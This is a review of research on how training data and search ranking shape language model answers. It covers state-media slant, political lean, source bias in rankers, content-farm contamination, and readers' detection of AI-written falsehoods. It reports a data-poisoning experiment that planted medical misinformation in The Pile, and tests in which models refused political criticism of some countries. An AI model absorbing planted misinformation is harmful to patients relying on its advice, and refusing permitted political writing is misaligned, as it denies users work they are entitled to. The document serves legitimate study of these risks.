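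This result is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Only six of the 37 countries were in the lowest category. But two checks make the result more convincing. Questions about the United States and China, asked in the same languages, generally didn't produce the pattern, so these languages don't simply make models more positive about everything. The results also stayed mostly the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the reference language. Researchers could repeat the training experiment for other countries using the 118 million state media articles collected for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

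By the time *Nature* published the six studies in May 2026, companies had retired most of the models tested. The team therefore reran the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page reports that every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same link with press freedom as before. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models also completed more of the memorised phrases. The comparison with older models isn't exact, because the newer ones received an extra instruction to continue the text directly.

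The reruns leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original studies mostly kept them. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions in the cross-national test, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third. If a model refuses the questions on which it is most slanted, its remaining answers will make it look less slanted than it is.

### Rival explanations

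People who write in Chinese may be warmer about China regardless of state instructions. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable to China. But scripted news had a larger effect, even compared with other news on similar topics. Several commercial models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which national pride wouldn't explain. It is hard to separate writers' own views from state influence completely, because the ordinary web pages came largely from a censored internet and nobody has a sample of what people in China would have written without censorship.

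The language of a question can also affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to propaganda. In a small additional study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers in much the same way. A model that gives Denmark's vaccination advice to people who ask in Danish is probably helping most of them.

Deliberate tuning by developers seems an unlikely explanation, since it is hard to see why several American companies would make their models favour China, and only in Chinese. A developer's influence might look more like the pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared models in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. The gap between its answers in the two languages was small because its English answers were already strongly pro-China.

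Developers could also introduce a slant without meaning to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven open models before and after post-training. They described international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles so that a preference for one role wouldn't look like a preference for a country. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. After post-training, all three Western models had shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models had shifted towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no clear preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

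Qwen's base model had learned mainly from Chinese text but did not side with China, which is evidence against the theory that such text is enough to make a model do so. But Qwen was also the only model to end up clearly pro-China, and with just seven models the overall pattern could be chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice between two countries failed to reveal.

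Their results by language fit Waight and colleagues' account better than the title suggests. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, before any post-training. Most of these differences were small, but they were in the direction that training text would produce. Post-training then widened the gap in all three Western models. Asking in Chinese raised the odds that Llama 3 would side with China by only about 6% before post-training, but roughly doubled them afterwards. However, the average widening across all seven models was small enough to be chance, so the widening in the Western models may not be a real effect. If it is, Western post-training may make models more critical of China mainly in English, in which case part of the gap in American chatbots comes from their English answers.

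### Party politics

Training data can lean politically even without a censor. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of models whose developers had published the training text. Samples from the pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, though only about 5% of documents leaned either way. Here again, a model learns most of what it knows about a topic from a small part of the corpus.

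The researchers then compared the balance of views in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation was strong, at 0.88, and most base models already showed it. However, eight issues are few, and language models classified the documents. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in a check against human labels, so the true imbalance may be larger. Ceron and colleagues didn't change the training data, so they can't establish that the imbalance caused the models' answers.

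### What later training does to a slant

Post-training can reduce a slant. When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction examples for Llama 2 into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Their main experiment had used mostly English examples, which seem to have left more of the slant in the Chinese answers. A company that checks and corrects its model mainly in English could easily miss such a slant.

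A model can also appear neutral while keeping the slant internally. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used material from the US Congress to find a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that tracks partisan identity. Strengthening or removing this pattern as the model wrote changed the politics of the text. The model had already been through post-training, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) concludes that this training makes its output look neutral but leaves the partisan structure intact. Ordinary users can't adjust a model's internal activity, so it is unclear how often the hidden slant affects them. But an audit of typical answers alone would underestimate the slant.

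Post-training can also add slant. The post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined contained less political text than the pretraining data, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in one dataset and 4.5 to 1 in another. Bladon and Bent found that most of Qwen's measurable preference for China appeared during post-training.

Refusals are another form of added slant. Writing in *Fortune*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Working from Australia, the board's researchers asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote every flyer about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused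 requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually cited those countries' criminal laws, including those against insulting the monarch.

A model may learn from its training text that such laws exist, but applying them to a user in Australia looks more like excessive caution from post-training. This caution also seems avoidable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

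### False medical text

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science website Good Authority, they say there is "every reason to believe" that governments will try in future. Some publishers may already be trying, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, whose pages have reached web archives. Experiments on "data poisoning", which means deliberately planting harmful text in training data, suggest that such an attempt might need little text.

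Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well on the standard tests of medical language models as models trained on the original text.

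The overall share of misinformation is again a misleading measure of the risk, because a tiny fraction of the whole dataset can be a large fraction of the text on a rarely mentioned subject. According to Alber and colleagues' supplementary data, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from research papers and their abstracts, which may dilute a small amount of misinformation. But some concepts, such as the names of particular medicines, appear far less often than depression or strokes, so there is less text to dilute misinformation about them.

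Standard tests can miss the damage because they average over many subjects. If only ten of a test's 1,000 questions cover the affected subjects, a model that went from answering all ten correctly to getting all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point. Many medical tests are also multiple-choice, and recognising the right option is easier than writing safe advice.

The experiment used only one training dataset, as Carew points out in a summary for physicians, and post-training might remove some of the errors in a commercial product. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to test individual subjects in detail without knowing which ones an attacker had chosen.

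## Experiments on search ranking and the reuse of generated text

Text that a search system ranks highly can mislead readers even if no model was trained on it. To study this, researchers change the collection of documents that the system searches and leave the language models unchanged. Some test whether ranking programs favour machine-written text over human text with the same meaning. Others feed generated text back into the collection and track how the results change.

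### Keyword ranking and neural ranking

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that remains a standard baseline, ranks pages by the words they share with the query. For each word in the query, it computes

rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × page length ÷ average page length))

and then adds up the results. Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and k and b are constants, often set to 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is roughly the logarithm of the number of pages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. A word that appears on one page in ten has a rarity of 2.3, and a word that appears on one page in 10,000 has a rarity of 9.2, so the unusual word counts four times as much. Repetition helps less and less. On a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4 and ten by about 2, and no amount of repetition takes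 it past 2.2. BM25 only matches words, so a page about automobiles gets no credit for a query about cars.

A neural ranker compares meanings instead. A small language model, often a version of Google's BERT, turns the query into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and does the same for every page in advance. The ranker scores each page by multiplying its list with the query's, number by number, and adding up the products. Developers train the model on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant, adjusting it until those passages score higher than others. Many use MS MARCO, a large public collection of search questions and labelled passages.

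Search systems often add a re-ranker, which processes the query and a page together and reorders the top hundred or so results. A large language model can do this too, but *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) notes that judging relevance this way can take several orders of magnitude more computing resources than keyword matching, so it is impractical for every page in a large index.

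### Rankings of human texts and their machine rewrites

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took two standard test collections, one of 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and one of about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, and had Llama 2 rewrite every text. The prompt left out the test queries, so the model couldn't tailor its version to them. Each human text was thus paired with a machine-written version that should answer the same queries equally well. The researchers and their colleagues checked 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was machine-written. They judged the two texts equally relevant in 98% to 100% of cases and equally well written in 86% to 90%.

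Dai and colleagues then put all the texts into one collection and recorded how often each ranker placed a relevant human or machine text first. ANCE, a neural ranker, placed a human-written abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a machine-written one for 24.7%. They express the gap between the two rates as a percentage of their average, which gives −47 here. The scale runs from −200 to 200, and a negative figure means that machine text did better. Across four neural rankers, the gap was between −25.5 and −47.0 for the abstracts and between −7.1 and −51.8 for Wikipedia. BM25 favored human text, at +23.9 for the abstracts and +16.5 for Wikipedia, perhaps because people also wrote the queries and used similar vocabulary.

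ChatGPT's rewrites of the abstracts also did better than the originals in all four neural rankers, while BM25 ranked rewrites and originals first equally often. The advantage of generated text was even larger in re-rankers. When a model called monoT5 reordered BM25's top hundred abstracts, Llama 2's rewrites ranked first for 39.7% of queries and the human originals for 19.7%.

Comparing human and machine-written texts with the same meaning makes the test fair but also very sensitive, because a tiny difference in score decides which text ranks first. Over the top five places, the neural rankers' gap for the abstracts was only −5.5 to −14.2, which suggests that the lower-ranked version was usually close behind. A human page that answered the question clearly better than a machine-written one could still rank higher.

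### Is predictable wording the cause?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the machine rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict. Neural rankers usually start out as language models, so predictable wording might raise a text's score.

To test this, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature reduces perplexity but hardly changes the meaning. In three collections, the versions with lower average perplexity received higher average scores from ANCE, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

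They also tried to estimate how much of the score difference between human and machine twins comes from perplexity. Of 18 estimates, covering six rankers and three collections, ten were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Only one of the ten came from the collection of scientific papers. The method also assumes that a machine rewrite affects the score only through perplexity, which is doubtful because rewriting also changes a text's length, vocabulary and structure.

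Wang and colleagues support the explanation by proving that, in a simplified ranker, adjusting a document's embedding to make its words easier to predict also raises its score for a relevant query. If this holds in practice, a ranker built on a better language model should be both more accurate and more biased, which would make source bias hard to remove without losing accuracy. The proof assumes, among other things, that training a language model to rank preserves the link between its embeddings and the words they stand for.

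### What rankers learn from relevance labels

Dai and colleagues tested four neural rankers, all trained on MS MARCO, so their experiment couldn't separate the effect of neural ranking from that of the training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) therefore compared rankers before and after training on MS MARCO. Before that training, the rankers had learned without any human relevance labels. The table gives the gap for first place on the same scale as above, so negative figures again indicate an advantage for machine text.

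| Ranker | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid All version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the rankers had no common preference. Afterwards, they favoured machine text in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards machine text, but in three of the eight cases the ranker moved towards human text. The training also seems to have damaged some of the rankers. The TQGen+ version of AugTriever placed a relevant abstract, human or machine, first for 46% of queries before training and for less than 10% afterwards. Contriever is the most convincing case in the table, because the trained version, which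 was publicly available, stayed accurate and reversed its preference on both collections.

When Xion and Nejdl trained the four rankers on human-written Wikipedia passages instead, all of them favoured human text, with gaps of +32.6 to +96.4. When they used machine rewrites of those passages, Contriever's gap fell from +96.4 to −49.7, and two of the other three rankers also slightly favoured machine text. This suggests a feedback loop besides model collapse. As machine-written pages become more common, developers may train rankers on more of them, and those rankers may then favour machine text more strongly.

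Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs of twins. They measured perplexity with each ranker's own model and checked whether the more predictable twin got the higher score. The more predictable twin scored higher about half the time or less, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. The measurement is imperfect because it required reattaching BERT's original word-predicting component to a model that had since changed. Still, one would expect a figure well above 50% if low perplexity were the main cause.

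A larger study the same year helps to reconcile these results. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 rankers on 14 datasets. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 pairings of ranker and dataset, although some differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and rankers trained without labels showed mixed preferences. The researchers then took three of the rankers trained without labels and trained them on MS MARCO. The rankers moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons, and afterwards they favoured it in 38. Lengthening the machine passages, which had often been shorter than the human ones, didn't reverse the preference.

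Huang and colleagues trace the effect to the labels. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A ranker learns to score the marked passages above the others, and any feature that separates the two groups can help it do so, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the query. In simplified form,

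score ≈ match in meaning + bonus for looking like a marked passage

Machine text then gets the bonus because it happens to have similar surface features. In the rankers' embeddings, the average shift from a human text to its machine-written counterpart is partly in the same direction as the average shift from an unmarked passage to a marked one.

Perplexity explains only a small part of this resemblance. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Most of those documents also differ in topic, which would hide some of the effect, but Xion and Nejdl's comparison of twins found little sign of it too.

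Huang and colleagues tested the label-based account by varying the passages that a ranker learns to score low. When people had marked these passages as relevant to other queries, their style was similar to that of the passages the ranker learns to score high, and the average preference for machine text was small, at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference rose to 0.109 when the low-scoring passages were instead similar-looking ones from the wider collection. But changing these passages also changes how hard the training task is, and the less biased rankers were less accurate. Huang and colleagues therefore call relevance labels a plausible contributor and don't rule out other causes.

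The labels probably also put some human writing at a disadvantage. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that a simple classifier could predict from a document's embedding alone whether people would have judged it relevant to any query. Documents with low predictions were harder to find even when they were relevant, though the effect was weaker and less consistent in BM25. The documents that annotators had marked as relevant tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, whereas niche, fragmentary or very technical documents had often gone unjudged. Language models also typically write tidy overviews of popular subjects when asked for a web page. A specialist's note containing the only record of some fact looks different, so a ranker trained on these labels could rank it low even if no machine-written page competed with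 it.

### What remains of the claim

There is good evidence that rankers trained on MS MARCO tend to place a machine rewrite above the human text it came from, but the broader claim that neural rankers favour machine text is too strong. The preference depends on the training data, which developers can change. Perplexity doesn't explain much of it.

A clear preference in ranking may not carry over to the answer a user reads. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) gave three language models source documents, told them whether a person or an AI had written each one, and asked for answers with citations. Adding this information changed citation quality by 3% to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human. Abolghasemi and colleagues suggest this as a rival explanation for earlier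 reports that models prefer machine text. But the two preferences can also coexist, since a ranker might place a machine-written page high in the results and an answering model might then pass over it because of its label. That protection would be easy to defeat on the open web, because a content farm can put a person's name on machine-written pages.

Researchers have tried three ways of removing source bias:

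- Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a machine rewrite scored higher than its original. As they made the penalty heavier, the preference moved from machine text to human text, and the rankers stayed accurate on the human collection.
- Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of perplexity from 128 examples and subtracted it from every score, which requires no retraining. On the general collection they used for the estimate, the gap for a ranker called TAS-B, measured over the top three places, shrank from −49.2 to −10.0. However, ANCE's went from −21.0 to +35.0, so the method replaced one bias with a larger one. On a collection of scientific papers where ANCE had been almost neutral, at −1.6, the correction pushed it to +26.3. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points.
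- Huang and colleagues removed the part of each embedding that lies along the average direction from human to machine text. On five datasets, this left 10% of ANCE's original bias but 48% to 67% of the bias in four other rankers. It also worked on text from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, reducing the bias in 23 of 25 tests.

These corrections can make a ranker treat a human text and its rewrite more equally, but none of them checks whether a page is true, so a false page written by a person benefits as much as an accurate one. Dai and colleagues also point out that users may not care who wrote a page if it meets their needs. The main reason to correct the bias is that the people who did the original work lose visits when a rewrite outranks it.

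### How synthetic pages take over the results

Source bias concerns competition between one human text and one rewrite, but a content farm can publish many versions. Yu and colleagues, who work at the South Korean search company Naver, tested the effect of this using 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. For each question, they collected ten web pages through Google's search interface, then added synthetic pages one at a time until there were twenty. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, wrote each synthetic page by merging a random selection of the ten originals. They instructed it to act as a search optimisation specialist and to include distinctive keywords from those originals.

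Yu and colleagues measured three kinds of contamination:

- **Pool contamination** is the share of all available pages that are machine-written.
- **Exposure contamination** is the machine-written share of the top ten results.
- **Citation contamination** is the machine-written share of the pages that the final answer cites.

Ten original and twenty synthetic pages give a pool contamination of 67% (20 ÷ 30). In a separate test, the researchers added twenty misleading pages to the ten originals instead. The table shows the results for two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether they were correct.

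| Synthetic pages added | Ranker | Pool | Exposure | Citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 20 search-optimised | BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| 20 search-optimised | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| 20 misleading | BM25 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 misleading | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

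If the rankers had picked pages at random, about 67% of the top ten would have been synthetic. The actual figure was about 80%, or roughly one extra place in ten. The advantage was larger when there were ten pages of each kind: synthetic pages had an exposure of 68% under BM25 and 76% under GPT-5-nano, compared with 50% by chance. BM25 had favoured human text in Dai and colleagues' main experiment, but here the generator had put the right keywords into its pages. Synthetic pages can therefore take over search results even without source bias in neural rankers.

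The synthetic pages had an advantage partly because more of them were correct. GPT-5-mini judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals, perhaps because merging several pages gave each synthetic page more chances to include the right answer. On average, each question had about 13 correct synthetic pages and 5 correct originals, so a ranker that chose at random among the correct pages would fill about 72% of the places with synthetic ones. By this rough calculation, correctness accounts for a bit less than half of the excess over 67%, the synthetic share of all pages. Keywords and presentation probably account for much of the rest.

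The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, and with 1,000 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because a company that tracked only accuracy would notice nothing. They infer a loss of diversity from the share of synthetic pages and don't measure it directly, but the inference is reasonable because all twenty synthetic pages came from the same ten originals and so added no independent evidence. A user who saw eight pages agree might take this as confirmation, even if the claim in all eight came from one original.

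For the test with misleading pages, GPT-5-nano wrote attractive drafts without using the originals and then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. BM25 kept most of these pages out of the top ten, but they took 24% of the places when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two thirds. Their share may have fallen because adding many similar pages makes their words more common, which lowers the rarity score BM25 gives those words. When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, almost none of the misleading ones reached the top ten. The answers cited hardly any misleading pages under either ranker, which suggests that the answering model also filtered them out.

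That result is encouraging, though the attack was fairly weak. The misleading pages lacked the originals' keywords, and 38% of them still gave the right answer. A more capable attacker would copy a well-ranked page and change only the fact that matters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated generic optimisation by a language model, not by an expert.

### Feeding answers back into the collection

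In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) let each round of machine-written answers become source material for the next, whereas Yu and colleagues always drew their synthetic pages from a fixed set of originals. They sampled 200 questions from each of four standard sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first answered the questions without any documents, and the researchers added these answers to a collection of human text. In each later round, the models retrieved documents from the collection and wrote new answers, which also went into it. The researchers removed any wording that might identify the author as an AI.

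The title refers to a theory from the 1970s that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it seem even less popular. In this case, human text drops out of view without anyone choosing to be silent.

With only five machine answers per question in the collection, those answers took 81% to 86% of the top five places under a neural ranker called BGE. Under BM25, they took between 20% and 58%, depending on the question set. The models had written these texts specifically to answer the test questions, while the human documents had other purposes, so this isn't a clean test of source bias. The additions helped at first. In one question set, TriviaQA, the share of questions with a correct answer in BM25's top five rose from 62.5% to 82%.

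After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Part of this fall was due to the experiment's design, because five models had by then each contributed about ten answers to every question, enough to fill all 50 places. The search results had also become more alike. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth on the two question sets that Chen and colleagues report in most detail. Yet the models' own answers were about as accurate as before.

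The models' correct answers filled the top results with correct documents, while their wrong answers pushed correct human-written documents down. By the tenth round, nearly all the top documents matched the models' answers, right or wrong. Few answers then changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. Average accuracy stayed the same, but errors became harder to correct. At the start, someone who doubted an answer could often have found a better source lower in the results, but by the end those results mostly repeated the mistake.

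According to Liu, the same team's follow-up, *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), links the build-up of wrong documents to lasting failures on particular questions and develops ranking objectives meant to keep retrieval balanced.

### How a claim survives as "some say"

Chen and colleagues checked whether an answer contained the right fact. Liu's recirculation experiment also recorded how each article presented the false claim. Complete false claims appeared in 85 of the 96 final articles when outside material replaced the returning articles, and in 92 of 96 when the articles did return, a rise of 7.29 points. Open endorsement fell from 22 articles to 14, or 8.33 points.

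One of the twelve claims concerned a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars, which the false version moved from Washington to Houston. A typical article stated that "most community posts" placed the event in Houston and that others placed it in Washington. This accurately described the writer's material, because the continuing supply held six items with the false version for every two with the correct one. The article passed on the false location and the impression that most people agreed with it, although it didn't endorse that location.

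With recirculation, all eight final articles about this briefing included Houston without rejecting it, compared with six of eight without recirculation. None endorsed it. Liu then edited an earlier article to place the event "in one location" instead of in Houston. A model that received the edited version still wrote that most community posts named Houston.

The evidence is stronger for the rise in false claims than for the fall in endorsement. Liu's 95% interval for the rise runs from 2.1 to 13.5 points. For endorsement, it runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3, so there may have been no fall. But the rise in false claims came mostly from one model, Kimi K2.6, which wrote six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. Without recirculation, 85 of 96 articles already contained the claim, so there was little room for an increase.

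The six-to-two ratio of false to correct material matters for interpreting these results. The models were asked to write a short article from the material provided and were not asked to check it. If most of the material had been correct, "most say" would have favoured the truth, and the false version might have been mentioned only in passing or left out. Liu didn't test other ratios, so it is unclear how recirculation affects a false claim that starts out in the minority.

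### From laboratory collections to live search

Every experiment described above ranks pages by their text alone. Google also uses other signals, and a new content farm may lack the links and reputation of an established site. Google also groups similar pages, so whether searchers see a human text or its machine rewrite might depend on whether Google recognises the two as duplicates and which one it keeps. None of these experiments includes that step, so source bias could be much weaker in live search than in the laboratory.

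Other omissions cause the laboratory experiments to understate the problem. Real content farms can track how their pages rank and rewrite them until they do better, whereas the synthetic pages in these studies were never revised. The test questions also had answers that researchers already knew, and Yu and colleagues began with ten pages that Google had ranked highly. In a data void, there may be no good original page for a ranker to place above the synthetic ones or for an answering model to cite.

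The human-written documents in the collections don't change either. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, no new ones are added during the ten rounds. On the web, journalists report new events and readers complain about errors, which could slow the spiral. But writers who lose visitors may also stop publishing, which would speed it up.

Above all, the researchers chose how much machine-written text to add. Yu and colleagues measured an exposure of 80% in a collection where two out of every three pages were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues added five new documents to every question in every round. To apply either result to live search, we would need to know what share of the pages that could rank for a given query is machine-written. That share probably differs greatly between a popular recipe and an obscure medical question.

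## Experiments on whether readers recognise false text and are swayed by it

A false page that ranks highly, or an AI search answer that repeats it, misleads people only if they believe it. Some experimenters test this by showing people short texts and asking which are false. Others show people slanted text and then measure their opinions.

Many recognition studies also test whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote the text. This is a separate skill from spotting falsehoods, because much machine-written text is true and people write falsehoods too.

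### Truth and authorship in 2023

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people both questions about tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the 220 tweets, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the other half. Half of the tweets in each group were true.

| Tweets | Respondents judged truth correctly | Respondents guessed a machine wrote it |
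|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 33% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a person | 92% | 40% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |

Respondents were good at telling true tweets from false ones, probably because many of the false ones repeated famous myths. They did no better than chance at judging whether a person or a machine had written a tweet. They attributed 40% of false tweets to a machine, regardless of who had written them, and about a third of true ones. By the end, their average confidence in recognising machine text had dropped from 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, which seems appropriate given their performance.

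Spitale and colleagues found that people recognised true tweets as true 12 points more often when GPT-3 had written them than when humans had, but recognised false tweets as false only 3 points less often. The researchers suggest the explanation is that GPT-3's text was easier to understand.

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) found a larger gap for false text. Ten people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether news items were factual. Some items were false stories written by humans, from a collection based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and others came from ChatGPT.

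| Source of the false item | Share that readers caught |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT's paraphrase of a false story | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT's rewrite in a "serious, calm and informative" style | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT's article based on a false sentence | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT's invention when asked to write a piece of news | 9.6% |

The test contained no true stories, so these figures don't measure how well the ten readers told true from false. A reader who doubted everything would have scored 100%. The differences between the rows are more informative because the same people judged every kind of item. The drops for rewrites and expanded articles were too large to be chance, though ten readers is a very small sample.

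### Why fluent falsehoods are hard to catch

Someone who knows nothing about a subject has to judge a text by other signs, such as spelling mistakes, capital letters or an angry tone. A language model can remove all of these without changing the claim. Chen and Shu's rewrites kept the meaning of the original stories, but readers recognised far fewer of the rewrites as false than of the originals.

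False details are also hard to notice when most of the details around them are true. When ChatGPT invented news, the errors were often in dates, names, addresses, numbers and quotations, which look the same whether they are right or wrong. If an article contains twenty details and one is false, a reader who checks two at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A careless publisher would also spread errors like the invented birthday of Adam Kalai without meaning to.

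People who spread falsehoods also seem to mix them with facts. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. About a third of the claims manipulated information, and far fewer fabricated it outright.

### Larger and newer tests

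*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), the largest recent test, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short items about the war in Ukraine, half real and half fake. For half of the items, GPT-4o had produced a new headline, text and picture from an existing headline. Participants did not learn which items GPT-4o had produced until afterwards.

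People rated 57% of real items and 34% of fake ones as mostly or completely real. Authorship mattered much less, as people gave that rating to 47% of GPT-4o's versions and 44% of the human ones. The pattern was similar in nearly every country, including those that border Russia or Ukraine. Younger people and those who scored low on a test of careful reasoning were worse at telling real items from fake ones.

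With so many participants, chance can't explain much of this. But the study used only 24 items, all about one war, so a few of them could account for GPT-4o's small advantage. GPT-4o also started from existing headlines, so the study tests how well it presents falsehoods, not how well it invents them. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) also found little difference between AI-written and human-written fake articles about climate change, gender and vaccines, except that readers trusted the AI-written articles against vaccines more.

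Studies that claim people can't recognise machine-written text sometimes have weaker evidence than their headlines suggest. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that they can't, but about 98% of its texts were machine-written. If judgements were spread evenly across texts, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing. That total is also inconsistent with the paper's report that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.

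The same team's other papers from 2026 add to the doubts. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports that readers found GPT-4's text far more human than any other model's, while *Can Humans Tell?* reports no significant difference between models. *Can Humans Tell?* also reports that people who know more about fake news judge text better, with a correlation of 0.35 between this knowledge and accuracy in judging authorship. In *Interrupting the Chain*, which had 504 participants, people with more of this knowledge were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

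One result from *Interrupting the Chain* does fit Spitale and colleagues' findings. Readers correctly identified machine authorship for 59% of false machine-written texts but only 45% of true ones. People seem more likely to suspect that a machine wrote a text when it looks fake. If so, an accurate machine-written page will usually pass as human-written, and a site could build a reputation with such pages before publishing anything false.

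Loth and colleagues also report that participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71% on their first ten texts to 61% on texts 21 to 30. They call this finding exploratory because participants who continued that long may differ from those who stopped earlier. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that readers stay alert through a long session online.

Guo and colleagues used harder material than the old myths used in 2023. They asked 749 American adults to rate how believable claims about recent events were. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. Without any help, people had a 76% chance of rating a true claim above a false one, compared with 50% for guessing. However, because GPT-4o wrote only the false claims, a reader who disliked its style could have scored well without knowing any of the facts.

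GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write better. None of these studies shows how well people recognise and resist false text from the best models of late 2026, but people are unlikely to find it easier.

### Automated checkers

A platform could ask a language model to check text for falsehoods. In 2023, Chen and Shu found that GPT-4 caught 49% of the human-written PolitiFact stories when it answered without reasoning first. The rate fell to 35% after ChatGPT rewrote the stories and to 22% for articles expanded from a false sentence. GPT-4 caught 10% of the news that ChatGPT had invented, about the same as the human readers. When it reasoned first, GPT-4 caught 63% of the PolitiFact stories, but it still caught fewer after they were rewritten.

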